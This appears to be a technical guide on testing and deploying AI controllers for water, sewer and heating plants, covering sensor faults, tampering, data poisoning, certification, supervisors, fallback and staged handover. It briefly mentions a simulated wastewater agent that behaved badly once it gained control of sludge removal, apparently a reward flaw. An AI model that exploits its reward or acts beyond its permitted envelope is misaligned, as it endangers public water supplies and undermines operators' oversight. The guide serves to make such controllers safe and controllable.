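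CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with how often the real event occurs. If a utility has 50 tanks and each level sensor sticks once in five years, it has ten real faults a year. The 6 cm alarm would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms a year, so about one alarm in 120 would be real. The accumulating check would produce about six false alarms a year, so most of its alarms would be real. CISA also warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

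No setting catches very slow drift. A level sensor that drifts 1 cm a day is off by 30 cm after a month, but the error it adds each hour is far below the allowance. Only comparing the sensor with a fixed reference, such as a technician's dipstick or a float at a known height, will reveal the drift.

### Working from estimates, with less authority

Other instruments can also replace a failed sensor for a while. If the example tank loses its only level sensor when the water is at 3.0 m, a simple controller can hold the level roughly steady by matching the metered inflow to the metered outflow. If meter error leaves the true flows 4 m³/h apart, the level drifts 1 cm an hour and takes 150 hours, about six days, to reach a limit. That is usually enough time to fit a new sensor, provided the float switches still work and no pipe leaks.

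Most sewer overflow structures weren't designed as measuring weirs, which makes direct measurement impractical. In *Estimation of combined sewer overflow discharge*, Ahm, Thorndahl and colleagues instead estimate the spill from local water levels. Because this estimate depends on the level sensors, it can't be used as an independent check on them. Brødbæk (2013) developed a method for validating sewer readings in real time, before a controller uses them.

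An agent loses many readings at once when the communications network fails. Dantzer and Kerkez (2025) note that severe storms often cause flooding and communications failures at the same time, and propose giving each controller in a drainage system its own approximate model of the whole system so it can keep working during an outage. The model's estimates become less reliable the longer the outage lasts.

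The agent's authority should shrink as its measurements become less reliable. In the tank example, the supervisor could narrow the allowed range of levels by 1 cm at each end for every hour without a valid reading. The local fallback takes over once the range is too narrow to be useful, or when two instruments give conflicting readings that nobody can explain. For chlorine, the fallback is a fixed dose per litre while a technician takes samples by hand. CISA also advises training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

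The agent may not detect a missing reading. A neural network needs a number for every input, and some programs fill a gap with zero, which a pump controller would treat as an empty tank. The program that prepares the inputs should mark each reading as valid or invalid, and the designers should either train the policy with those marks or keep it from running without valid readings.

### How learned drainage controllers cope with bad signals

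The evidence that learned controllers tolerate imperfect data comes mostly from simulated drainage systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Data for Real-Time Stormwater System Control*, Saliba, Bowes and colleagues (2020) simulated a system loosely based on Norfolk, Virginia, with three controllable valves. From ten years of rainfall records, they chose 100 days on which the system flooded with its valves fully open. They trained the controller on 85 of those days and tested it on the other 15.

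Three agents were each trained on data of a different quality. The first had perfect readings and forecasts. The second had forecast errors of up to 5 per cent for the current hour and 10 per cent for the next. The third had the same forecast errors, plus errors of up to 10 per cent in readings of the system's state, including water levels. Compared with leaving the valves open, the agents cut flooding by an average of 69.2, 67.9 and 73.0 per cent respectively.

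It would be odd if worse data made a controller better. The researchers suggest that noise may have led the agent to explore more, or that the difference is just variation between training runs. The experiment tested random errors that average out to zero, which are much less dangerous than a sensor that reads 10 per cent low all week. Each agent had also trained on the kind of noise it met in the tests, which made them easier. The agents sometimes swung valves rapidly between closed and fully open, which would be hard on real equipment.

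Saliba and colleagues did not test failed sensors, which they call a key topic for further work. They note that a person might recognise a pond depth reading of zero as improbable, while an agent could keep flooding the pond because the sensor reads low.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of uncertain signals' impact on deep reinforcement learning-based real-time control strategy*, included both systematic and random errors in simulated water-level signals. The spread of results was 15 to 82 per cent smaller with the reinforcement learning (RL) controller than with rule-based control. They concluded that RL is robust and could be reliably applied to safety-critical drainage systems.

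A literature table in *Real-time control of combined sewer systems* (van der Werf, Kapelan and Langeveld, 2023) lists a less favourable result from the same study, a 59 per cent loss of performance with errors of up to 25 per cent in the monitored values. Both findings can be true, because a controller's performance can vary little under faulty signals and still be much worse than with perfect ones. For example, a rule-based controller might spill between 80 and 120 units of sewage under faulty signals, averaging 100, while a learned controller spills 40 with perfect signals and between 60 and 80 with faulty ones. The learned controller's spread is half as wide, but the faulty signals have halved its advantage over the rules. Zhang's conclusion about safety-critical use goes further than either figure supports.

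Van der Werf and colleagues tested a model predictive controller in a simulation of Eindhoven's sewers, using real forecasts and operating records. Forecast errors had little effect as long as the controller replanned often enough. Simplifying the controller's model reduced performance more, as did assuming that pumping and treatment capacity stayed constant when it fluctuated. In smaller storms, a controller that made this assumption about capacity caused more overflow than leaving every control at a fixed, well-chosen setting. An agent therefore needs a measurement of each pump's actual flow as well as the last command it sent. The study left sensor errors to future work.

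Research on traffic lights has studied complete sensor failure in more depth. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated sensors that failed in bursts, about 16 per cent of the time. Reinforcement-learning controllers trained without failures became very unreliable. Those trained with failures lost a little performance but still beat conventional controllers that had correct data. In *Beyond static snapshots*, which also simulates traffic, a learned controller that could infer conditions from neighbouring junctions lost 25 per cent of its performance when a fifth of the sensors failed, compared with 62 per cent for a rule that relied on local queues. Water moves differently from cars, so these figures don't apply to water systems, but training with failed sensors takes little enough extra effort that a water utility should expect it of any supplier.

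### Tampering

People sometimes falsify commands or settings on purpose. In 2000, a man who had worked for a contractor on the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, interfered with pumping stations over several weeks and spilled hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that intruders had altered pressure values at a water facility and degraded service to its community. Neither case depended on an AI agent, but an agent adds another account that can send commands and gives attackers more reason to tamper with the readings it uses.

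Segmentation divides the network into zones, so that someone who breaks into the billing system can't reach the pumps. CISA also recommends pushing data out of the control network, through one-way links where possible, so that an outside AI system needs no standing access. This arrangement suits forecasting, maintenance advice and training. An agent that runs pumps has to send commands back, so it can't work from the outside end of a one-way link. The utility should run it inside the control network, export its logs, and bring in each new version by a reviewed, deliberate transfer. If the agent needs outside information, such as a rain forecast, a separate program can fetch it and pass on a few numbers in a fixed format.

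Authentication lets a PLC confirm who sent a setpoint and that nobody changed it in transit. The agent's account should be able to write only the setpoints it needs. CISA advises giving the agent its own identity in the logs, which helps investigators separate its actions from those of operators and intruders. Even with authentication, an agent that receives false readings will send harmful commands. The mass-balance check and the sensor vote can expose such readings, provided that one stolen password doesn't give access to all the instruments.

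Training data needs protection for longer, because an altered record can affect every policy trained on it. CISA warns of both deliberate and accidental data poisoning. Readings from a fouled analyser, for example, can poison the data accidentally. Utilities should keep the original logs where nobody can edit them, record every correction to the training copy, and exclude periods when a sensor was known to be faulty. The logs also need to stay private. CISA notes that centralised operating data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack, and that a model may retain some of its training data.

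## Testing before live operation

Engineers cannot stage a burst main or a chemical spill on a live network to see how a new agent responds, so they have to do most of their testing elsewhere. They test in four stages, starting with the cheapest and fastest.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the plant responds to the agent's commands over days or years | Anything the model leaves out |
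| Replay of past data | How the agent handles real, untidy readings | What the plant would have done under different commands |
| Deliberate search for failures | Dangerous conditions that nobody thought to test | How often those conditions occur |
| Real controllers, simulated plant | Errors in timing, units and fallback | Worn pumps, stuck valves, flat batteries |

### Simulators for pipes and drains

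EPANET calculates the flow in every pipe, the pressure at every junction and the level in every tank over a simulated period of hours or days. It also tracks the age of the water and the concentration of a chemical such as chlorine. According to EPA, it has an option to lower customers' demand when the pressure falls, which matters when a pipe bursts. Without this option, a simulation would show taps running at full flow even when the main is empty. Extensions model reactions between several substances and connect EPANET to live operating data, so that engineers can keep checking the model against the plant.

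EPANET models the network as a series of steady states, usually minutes to an hour apart, so it can't show a pressure surge that lasts for seconds. An agent that closes valves too quickly could therefore pass every EPANET test. Testing for surges requires a simulator that follows pressure waves in steps of a fraction of a second.

For drainage, EPA's *Storm Water Management Model (SWMM)* calculates runoff from rainfall and routes it through sewers, basins, pumps and weirs. It can simulate overfull pipes, reverse flow and water standing in the street. Engineers can write rules to control the simulated pumps and gates, or let an agent control them.

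Before testing an agent, an engineer should run the plant's existing controller in the simulator with last month's demand and compare the results with the plant's records. If the simulated tank level is off by up to 10 cm, an agent that lets the simulated level come within 10 cm of a limit hasn't passed.

### The scenarios a test set must hold

Testing an agent on an ordinary week of operation reveals few of the ways it could be dangerous, so the test set also needs the following events. The utility should write a pass condition for each event before it sees any results.

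| Scenario | What to vary | Example of a pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Burst main | Place, size, time of day | Other districts keep their minimum pressure |
| Fire flow | Hydrant, duration, starting tank level | At least 20 psi at every junction |
| Storm | Intensity, path, time since the last storm | No spill while a basin has usable space |
| Power loss | Duration, stations affected | No overflow; pumps restart one at a time |
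| Contamination | Substance, place, time | Doses stay within limits; the right outlet shuts |
| Sensor fault | Stuck, drifting, late or missing readings | True levels and doses stay within limits |

Free software covers much of this list. EPA's *WNTR Overview Factsheet* describes WNTR, a tool built with Sandia National Laboratories that models power cuts, earthquakes, fires, pipe breaks and contamination. According to EPA's *WNTR Tutorials Factsheet*, users can run a series of simulations to see how breaks or fire demand at different hydrants affect the network. EPyT-Flow adds faults in the control equipment. *A Toolbox for Supporting Research on AI in Water Distribution Networks* (2024) lists its 13 ready-made events: three kinds of leak, three actuator events, five sensor faults and two communication events. The agent has to be running the pumps during each simulated event, since its control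 decisions may cause a network to fail in a burst that it survived under its old rules.

Testing an agent on only one version of each event isn't enough. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for water-quality monitoring and attack detection, simulates a 13-node network for 24 hours, with hourly results and two-hour pulses of chlorine at one node and turbidity at another. One pulse of each kind may be adequate for training a detector, but an agent could pass such a test because the pulse happened to enter far from its booster stations.

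Testing events in pairs takes many more runs than testing them one at a time. The six kinds of event form 15 pairs. If each event has 200 versions (ten places, five sizes and four starting times, say), there are 600,000 combinations, which would take a single computer more than a year at a minute each. It makes sense to start with pairs in which the events share a cause or one can lead to the other. A storm can cut the power and the radio link together, and a large fire lowers the pressure that keeps contaminants out of leaking pipes. A storm can also arrive when equipment has already failed, as at Richmond, where the backup switch and the batteries were useless.

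### What the chlorination scores show

Monsia and colleagues tested their evolved chlorine controllers and their RL baseline, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in a simulated three-day scenario that they had kept out of training. They scored the controllers on five objectives, for which lower scores are better. "Bounds" measures how far the chlorine concentration strays outside 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L, "unevenness" measures how much it differs between places, and "jumpiness" measures how much the injections change from one step to the next. The other two objectives are the total chlorine injected and the infection risk to simulated customers.

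| Controller | Bounds | Unevenness | Jumpiness | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 0.194 | – | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Constant 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 8.915 | – | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |
| Random, 0 to 250 mg/L | 0.408 | 4.289 | 87.024 | 533,400 | 4.431 |
| PPO | 0.114 | 0.195 | 3.658 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, objectives added in stages | 0.463 | 5.180 | 6.852 | 484,300 | 3.627 |

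The evolved controller in the paper's table scored better than PPO only on infection risk, by 30 per cent. PPO scored better on the other four objectives, and the evolved controller used 133 times as much chlorine. According to the abstract, however, the evolved controllers outperformed PPO.

The claim still has some merit, because PPO did almost nothing. Its scores are close to those of a constant 0.3 mg/L, and the water entering the network already contained 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L of chlorine. A controller that leaves such water alone will score well on bounds, evenness and cost until a contamination event, when customers need the chlorine.

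A constant dose of 250 mg/L, which uses no sensors or AI, is a harder baseline for the evolved controller to beat. The constant dose led to a marginally lower infection risk, but it used more than twice as much chlorine and went much further outside the bounds. The evolved controller's total works out to an average of 112 mg/L per station. Testing a constant dose of that size would have shown how much the neural network adds beyond injecting more chlorine, but the researchers didn't report such a test.

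Cognizant says the method found strategies that "maintained safe chlorine levels while reducing cost and improving stability". On this test, this was true only in comparison with heavy or random dosing. The evolved controller strayed from the target band about four times as far as PPO did.

The order in which the researchers introduced the objectives during evolution also greatly affected the resulting controller. Starting with bounds and cost produced one that used a quarter as much chlorine as the controller in the table and scored better on everything except infection risk, which was 5.14. Monsia and colleagues rightly call it a poor choice in practice. A utility that chose the controller with the most winning scores would have installed it, so controllers should have to meet a separate limit on infection risk.

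These results all come from one three-day scenario on one network, and the researchers want longer simulations and other network layouts. The test included contamination but no failed sensors or burst mains.

### A heating network in Darmstadt

Some of the clearest evidence on how simulated savings transfer to real equipment comes from heating. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's heating network has a boiler, hot-water storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. It can save money by storing heat when energy is cheap, much as a water utility can by filling a tank.

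The agent, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), made a decision every three minutes. Its commands replaced those of the rule-based controller on the PLC, while the local control loops continued to run pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, the rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | RL, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | RL, 3 real days |
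|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply-temperature error (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the agent cut costs by 18 per cent and held the supply temperature slightly better than the rules. On the real network, it cost about 4 per cent more than the rules, and its temperature error was three times as large. Its carbon dioxide emissions remained slightly lower.

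The Darmstadt team had calibrated the simulator against plant data, and over two days its totals were within 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. But accurate energy totals do not guarantee accurate timing, and temperature depends on timing. Several of the calibrated values also reached the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues read as a sign of unresolved model or measurement errors.

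The agent also followed an odd strategy, both in simulation and in reality. It kept the storage permanently active, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat-and-power unit. This steadied the network but made little use of changing electricity prices. The researchers attribute this to the lack of forecasts in the agent's inputs, a reward that may not have supported long-term savings, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later rewards. Those faults were present in the simulator too, so they don't explain the drop in performance on their own. The constant switching plausibly contributed to the drop, because it makes the result depend on exactly how the storage behaves. That behavior is hard to model, and the agent could observe it through only three temperature sensors per tank.

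Three days are too few to show which controller is cheaper. Each controller was run only once, and the stores started at different temperatures, which could account for some of the 0.3 ct/kWh difference. Three days also can't cover a full working week and a weekend, although the agent had trained on seven-day episodes to learn that pattern. The larger temperature error is harder to attribute to chance, but its normal variation is unknown without repeated runs.

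Other field tests suggest that simple rules are hard to outperform. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, compared home energy controllers on real equipment and found equal costs for simple rules, machine learning and optimisation. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a longer trial in which RL and MPC controllers each ran the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. Even with a month for each controller, the comparison needs to be corrected for differences in weather. A water utility should treat a saving found in simulation as a reason to continue testing and should not budget for it.

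### Replaying the plant's own records

In a replay, a program feeds last year's readings to the agent in order and records the commands the agent would have sent. Real records contain gaps, repeated time stamps, readings from sensors under repair and the extra hour when the clocks change, which simulators tend to leave out. Replay also shows where the agent's commands would have differed from what the operators did, and somebody should review each large difference.

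Replaying recorded data to an agent can't show how its actions would have changed later readings. Suppose a tank with a surface area of 400 m² stood at 3.00 m at 2 am, operators pumped in 180 m³/h and customers drew 120 m³/h. The record for 3 am shows 3.15 m. If the agent chooses to pump 300 m³/h at 2 am, the real level would have reached 3.45 m, but the replay still gives the agent a reading of 3.15 m. An agent that would overfill the tank every night can therefore appear safe in replay.

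A test that uses historical data should replay only the disturbances, such as demand, rain and prices, and let a simulator calculate the levels that result from the agent's own commands. Van der Werf and colleagues did this for Eindhoven's sewers. The Darmstadt team's *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* provides 16 months of minute-by-minute data on heat demand, electricity demand and prices for simulated and physical experiments.

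Records are still a biased sample. Sixteen months of records may include no major burst, and the demand recorded during a pressure failure is the amount of water customers received, which is less than they wanted.

### Searching for failures

A search program uses the result of each test to choose the next. If an agent handles a burst that loses 100 m³/h but fails at 200, the program tests 150, then 125 or 175, and seven tests locate the breaking point to within 1 m³/h. When several conditions vary at once, such as burst size, tank level and sensor error, the breaking point becomes a surface, and the program needs a statistical model to choose the next test.

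*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) builds such a search into a method for deciding whether to install a trained RL policy. It tests the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, but reports no results for water systems.

The method starts with a deployment contract that specifies the mix of conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure rate (5 per cent), the error rate allowed for the approval procedure (10 per cent) and the fallback controller. In the experiments, 70 per cent of the conditions were normal and 30 per cent stressful, with faults such as noisy sensors, delayed commands and drift.

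Each simulated test gets a score:

$$f = 1 - (0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,r)$$

Here $v$ is the rate at which the policy violates its limits, $c$ measures the worst outcomes, and $r$ is the recovery time as a share of the test. A score below 0.8 fails. A policy with $v = 0.1$, $c = 0.3$ and $r = 0.2$ scores 0.82 and passes, although it broke its limits a tenth of the time. That may be tolerable when controlling the moisture in paper, but a water utility would have to count any breach of a hard limit as a failure.

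The boundary search looks for conditions in which the score is close to 0.8. A Gaussian process, the same statistical tool that corrected Ledesma's tank model, predicts the score $\mu(x)$ under conditions $x$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that prediction. The next test is the one with the highest value of

$$-|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x),$$

where $w(x)$ is larger for conditions that are common under the contract, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. The search therefore favours tests near the boundary, in poorly known territory, and under conditions the plant is likely to meet. It needed about 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 to 320 for the three other search methods whose costs the paper reports.

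### Approve, reject or abstain

A neural network called the certifier then turns the search results into a risk score $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. Since the certifier can be wrong, Jang and colleagues check it on 500 other trained policies, using fresh scenarios drawn from the contract. They label a policy unsafe if it fails more than 5 per cent of those scenarios. Safe policies get an error of zero, and unsafe ones get $1 - \hat p$, which is large when the certifier thought an unsafe policy was fine. The 451st smallest of the 500 errors becomes the safety margin $q$. Statisticians call this conformal calibration. The verdict follows from two comparisons:

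- If $\hat p + q$ is at most 0.05, approve the policy.
- If $\hat p$ alone is above 0.05, reject it.
- Otherwise, abstain and use the fallback controller.

With a margin of 0.02, a policy that scores 0.01 is approved, one that scores 0.04 leads to an abstention, and one that scores 0.08 is rejected. A margin above 0.05 blocks every approval, and the margin gets that large as soon as 50 of the 500 policies are unsafe but received a score below 0.95 from the certifier.

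Averaged over the two plants, 4.4 per cent of the policies that the method approved were unsafe. The method judged 88.6 per cent of policies either safe or unsafe and abstained on the rest. For the best rival, the corresponding figures were 8.6 and 79.8 per cent. Without abstention, the method's share of wrong approvals rose to 16.4 per cent. Falling back also carries risk, because robust MPC, the kind of controller that served as the fallback, had a rate of 11.2 per cent on the same measure.

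The 4.4 per cent is a measurement. The mathematical guarantee is looser, allowing up to 10 per cent of all policies to be both unsafe and approved. If the method approved 20 policies out of 100 and ten of those were unsafe, half the approvals would be wrong but the guarantee would still hold. The standard for "safe" is also modest. A paper-mill test lasts eight hours, so a policy that fails one test in 20 would fail about once a week in continuous operation under those conditions.

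The guarantee assumes that the new policy comes from the same training process as the 500 others. A developer who trains 20 policies and submits only the best one breaks that assumption. The scenarios used for checking must be separate from those used in the search, because the search deliberately over-represents problem scenarios. Most importantly, the contract must match the real plant. Wrong approvals rose to 7.2 per cent when conditions differed from the contract by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent. Continual recalibration reduced the rate in the 30 per cent case to 9.2 per cent. Jang and colleagues state that the guarantees apply to the simulator, and recommend shadow mode as an additional check.

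Most utilities probably cannot carry out the full procedure, because it requires 200 policies to train the certifier and 500 more to calibrate it. But any utility could write the contract and allow a verdict of "not sure, keep the old controller", since both take almost no effort.

### Failures too rare to observe

A good test record can still say very little about rare accidents. If failures occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

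$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

| Trouble-free operation | Failure rate that the record rules out |
|---|---|
| 3 days | More than one a day |
| 90 days | More than 12 a year |
| 1 year | More than 3 a year |
| 30 years | More than one in 10 years |
| 3,000 years | More than one in 1,000 years |

Showing that an agent fails less than once in ten years takes about 30 plant-years of testing if no failures occur, and about 47 if one occurs. Thirty plants could collect 30 plant-years in one year, but only if they are alike and fail independently. They may not fail independently, because one regional storm may hit all of them at once.

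Simulation is faster. At 1,000 times real speed, 30 years take 11 days. Those years count only if the simulator produces bursts, fires and faults as often as they really happen, and most of the computing time goes on uneventful days. It is more efficient to test each kind of event separately. With no failures in $n$ randomly chosen tests, the upper bound on the chance of failing one is about $3/n$, so 300 clean tests give 1 per cent. Multiplying by how often the event occurs gives a yearly rate. The frequencies here are only examples:

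| Event | Times a year | Bound after 300 clean tests (failures a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | 2 | 0.02 |
| Burst main | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Stuck level sensor | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Large fire | 0.1 | 0.001 |

After 1,200 simulations, the bounds add up to 0.028 failures a year, or one in about 36 years. Each bound has its own 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the sum could be as low as 80 per cent. Ordinary days need their own tests, and the shortcut doesn't work for them. Because there are 365 a year, getting the bound below one failure in ten years takes about 11,000 simulated days without a failure, which is again 30 years.

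The tests for each event must be a random sample of the forms that event can take. Results from a failure search can't be used, because the search selects cases where the agent is likely to fail. The calculations don't cover events that nobody listed or physics that the simulator lacks, so an agent that passes every simulated test still needs an interlock.

### Proving what a small network will do

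Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a range. Take a tiny neural network that sets the pumping rate from the tank level $h$:

$$u = \text{ReLU}\big(300 - 600\,\text{ReLU}(h - 4.00)\big)$$

ReLU, a standard building block, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The supervisor's rule for this tank allows at most $120 + 400(4.5 - h)$ m³/h. For levels from 4.00 to 4.50 m taken together, the network's output can be as high as 300 and the limit as low as 120, so that comparison proves nothing. Cutting the range into slices solves the problem:

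| Level (m) | Highest output in the slice (m³/h) | Lowest limit in the slice (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 to 4.05 | 300 | 300 |
| 4.05 to 4.10 | 270 | 280 |
| 4.10 to 4.20 | 240 | 240 |
| 4.20 to 4.35 | 180 | 180 |
| 4.35 to 4.50 | 90 | 120 |

The output never exceeds the limit in any slice, so the network satisfies the rule at every level between 4.00 and 4.50 m. Simulations could not establish this, because they can test only a finite number of levels.

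The computation this method requires grows quickly with the number of sensors. The chlorine controllers in Monsia and colleagues' study read 19 sensors, and cutting each sensor's range into five slices would give 19 trillion combinations. Verification software uses tighter calculations to avoid checking most of them, but it can still fail on large networks. The evolved networks may also contain loops, which let earlier readings influence the current output, so a proof has to cover whole sequences of readings.

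A neural network that is proven to stay within its limit will still overfill the tank if the level sensor reads low. For most utilities, it is better to verify the runtime supervisor, a short program that enforces the same limits whichever agent is used.

### Real controllers, simulated plant

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the actual PLC, running the program it will use on site, to a computer that simulates the plant. The computer supplies the electrical signals that the sensors would send and calculates how the tank would respond to the PLC's outputs. The agent and its supervisor run on the machines they will use on site.

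This stage catches errors that a pure simulation misses, because in a simulation the agent and the plant are usually parts of one program. Suppose the agent sends a flow request of 180 in m³/h, but the PLC interprets the number as litres per second. That equals 648 m³/h, so the PLC runs the pump at its maximum of 300 m³/h. If the tank level is 4.35 m during an hour of low demand, it rises to 4.80 m, even though the agent, the supervisor and the PLC program each passed their own tests.

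Engineers can also use this setup to cause faults on purpose. They can unplug the network cable and time how long the PLC takes to reject the agent's old setpoint, freeze the agent while its computer stays on, or cut the power and watch the restart. It is also useful to send setpoints twice, late or out of order, and to make the fallback controller take over at the worst point of a storm.

A PLC's timers run at normal speed, so a 24-hour scenario takes 24 hours and a month of testing covers about 30 scenarios. The best ones to run are the worst cases from the earlier search. Because the rig uses imitation pumps and valves, testing on it would not have revealed Richmond's burned-out coil or dead batteries. Only a test on site can find those faults.

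### What to retest after a change

Test results apply only to the tested versions of the agent and the plant. Retraining a policy to fix its behaviour in storms may also change its behaviour in dry weather, because the same weights produce both.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | All scenarios, a new failure search and any formal proofs |
| New pump, valve or doser under the agent's control | The same, after a review of the reward |
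| New or moved sensor | Replay, sensor-fault scenarios and hardware tests |
| New pipes, tanks or large customers | Simulator calibration, then all scenarios |
| PLC program or network equipment | Hardware tests, including loss of power and communications |
| Supervisor limits | Boundary cases, formal proofs and hardware tests |
| Operating system or software library | Stored inputs, which should give the same commands as before, then hardware tests |

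The reward review in the second row comes from the simulated wastewater agent that behaved acceptably until it gained control of sludge removal.

Every past failure should become a permanent test case. Developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes the same cases will eventually fit it to those cases. The utility or an outside tester should therefore also keep a set of test scenarios hidden from the developers and replace them after use.

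Each update also restarts the agent's operating record. An agent that gets new weights every three months would have to run at 120 similar plants to collect 30 plant-years of operation before its next update. A utility that wants to learn from trouble-free operation has to leave the agent unchanged for long periods and retrain it only when drift or a known fault justifies restarting the record.

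## Handing over control in stages and taking it back

An agent that has passed every test away from the plant has still never controlled a real pump there. A utility can limit the risk by giving the agent authority gradually and taking some back if new evidence casts doubt on its safety or reliability.

### Five stages

The agent starts in shadow mode, where it reads live data and computes commands, but these are only recorded while the existing controller runs the plant. Next, the agent only advises, and then it acts with an operator's approval. Finally, it acts alone, first within a narrow operating envelope and later within a wider one.

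| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Shortest stay | What sends the agent back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Passes in simulation and on the real PLC | 12 months, with at least one large storm | A recorded command that would have broken a hard limit |
| Advice | An explanation for every large disagreement with the operators | 3 months | Advice that operators reject as dangerous |
| Action after approval | Operators accept most advice and can say why they rejected the rest | 3 months, partly in the wet season | A dangerous command, even if the operator caught it |
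| Narrow envelope | Fallback, interlocks and stop switch all work on site | 12 months | An interlock trip, a broken limit or a failed drill |
| Wider envelope | A year with few supervisor interventions | 3 months per extension | The same events, or a rise in interventions |

The durations are judgements. One official benchmark is the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written by regulators from ten US states and Ontario. It specifies a demonstration of at least six months, with a certified operator on duty, before a surface-water treatment works runs unattended. The board was considering conventional automation, and a six-month trial can easily miss the conditions that matter. If large storms arrive at random twice a year on average, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-2T}$, which is 37 per cent for six months and 14 per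 cent for a year. Real storms cluster in seasons, so a trial from November to April could miss every summer cloudburst. The first row therefore requires a storm as well as a number of months.

Shadow mode can check the supervisor's predictions. Each hour the supervisor predicts how the command actually sent will affect the tank, and the next reading shows the error. Like replay, shadow mode can't show how the plant would respond to the agent's commands, but the agent does have to handle raw data as it arrives. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) did something similar at a drinking-water plant, using RL methods to make predictions without controlling anything. It found the data noisy and often incomplete.

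The advice stage also shows why operators reject the agent's recommendations. An operator may reject one because a crew will be working on a main that afternoon, which no sensor measures. If the same reason keeps coming up, the agent needs another input or the supervisor needs another limit.

### What plants have deployed

The reported results come mostly from people with a stake in them:

| Site | What the software controls | Reported result | Who reports it |
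|---|---|---|---|
| Drayton Valley, Alberta | Coagulant dose, filter washing | 13% less chemical, 15% less wash water | Vendor and municipal association |
| Gold Bar, Edmonton | Chemical for odour scrubbers | 47% less chemical, or 25% lower chemical cost | Vendor; venture investor |
| K-water, South Korea | Eight treatment processes | 4% less chemical in the first trial; about $6.8 million a year across 43 plants | Operator |
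| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Acid gas removal | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Trade press, from the companies |

At Drayton Valley, researchers began on a small pilot plant that shares features with the town's main treatment plant, and Liu built the software to monitor and control it. According to *ISL Adapt*, from Alberta's machine-intelligence institute Amii, the pilot plant sent all its treated water to the sewer, so a bad dose could not reach a tap. A pilot plant is a useful extra stage for anyone who can afford one, because the agent acts on real equipment but nobody drinks the water.

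The commercial successor, RL Core Technologies, then moved to the town's own plant. By June 2025, its software was adjusting chemical doses and how often filters were washed there, according to *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025). The software runs on servers at the site, and operators set the ranges within which it may make changes. RL Core's own account, *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, confirms that the agent writes setpoints within limits that operators manage.

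The 13 per cent saving appears both there and in Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations*, but this is probably one measurement published twice. Alberta Municipalities gives no method. The company compares its agent with operators' dosing in 2025, which is fair only if the raw water was about equally hard to treat in both cases. A town manager says that chemical use is down and that the control room gets "fewer surprises", but she is quoted in the company's own press release. In the same release, issued in June 2026, RLCore (the company's newer spelling) claims savings of 15 to 25 per cent in chemicals and energy from live deployments, although its best-documented site falls below that range.

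RL Core claims a 47 per cent cut in scrubber chemical use in Edmonton, while Alberta Enterprise, a venture investor, reports a 25 per cent cut in chemical cost. The two figures may differ because they measure different things. Scrubbers clean foul air, so a mistake there would cause a bad smell rather than unsafe water, which makes them a sensible place to start handing over control.

RLCore also says that its product keeps learning on the live plant and needs no simulator. This makes it cheaper to install, but each update replaces the policy that passed the earlier stages. A utility buying such a system should ask to freeze the policy between reviews. Failing that, it could require updates in batches, so that engineers can run stored test cases on each new version before it controls the plant. *GVFs in the Real World* mentions a heating and ventilation controller that updated this way, once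 a day.

K-water, South Korea's public water company, has deployed AI control at the largest scale. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes separate models for each process, such as decision-tree ensembles, trained on one to three years of plant data. The models set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules every one to five minutes. To set the coagulant dose, the software sorts the raw water into one of ten types, then uses a model suited to conditions such as heavy rain or algae. These are non-generative agents, though they predict good settings from past operation and don't learn by reward.

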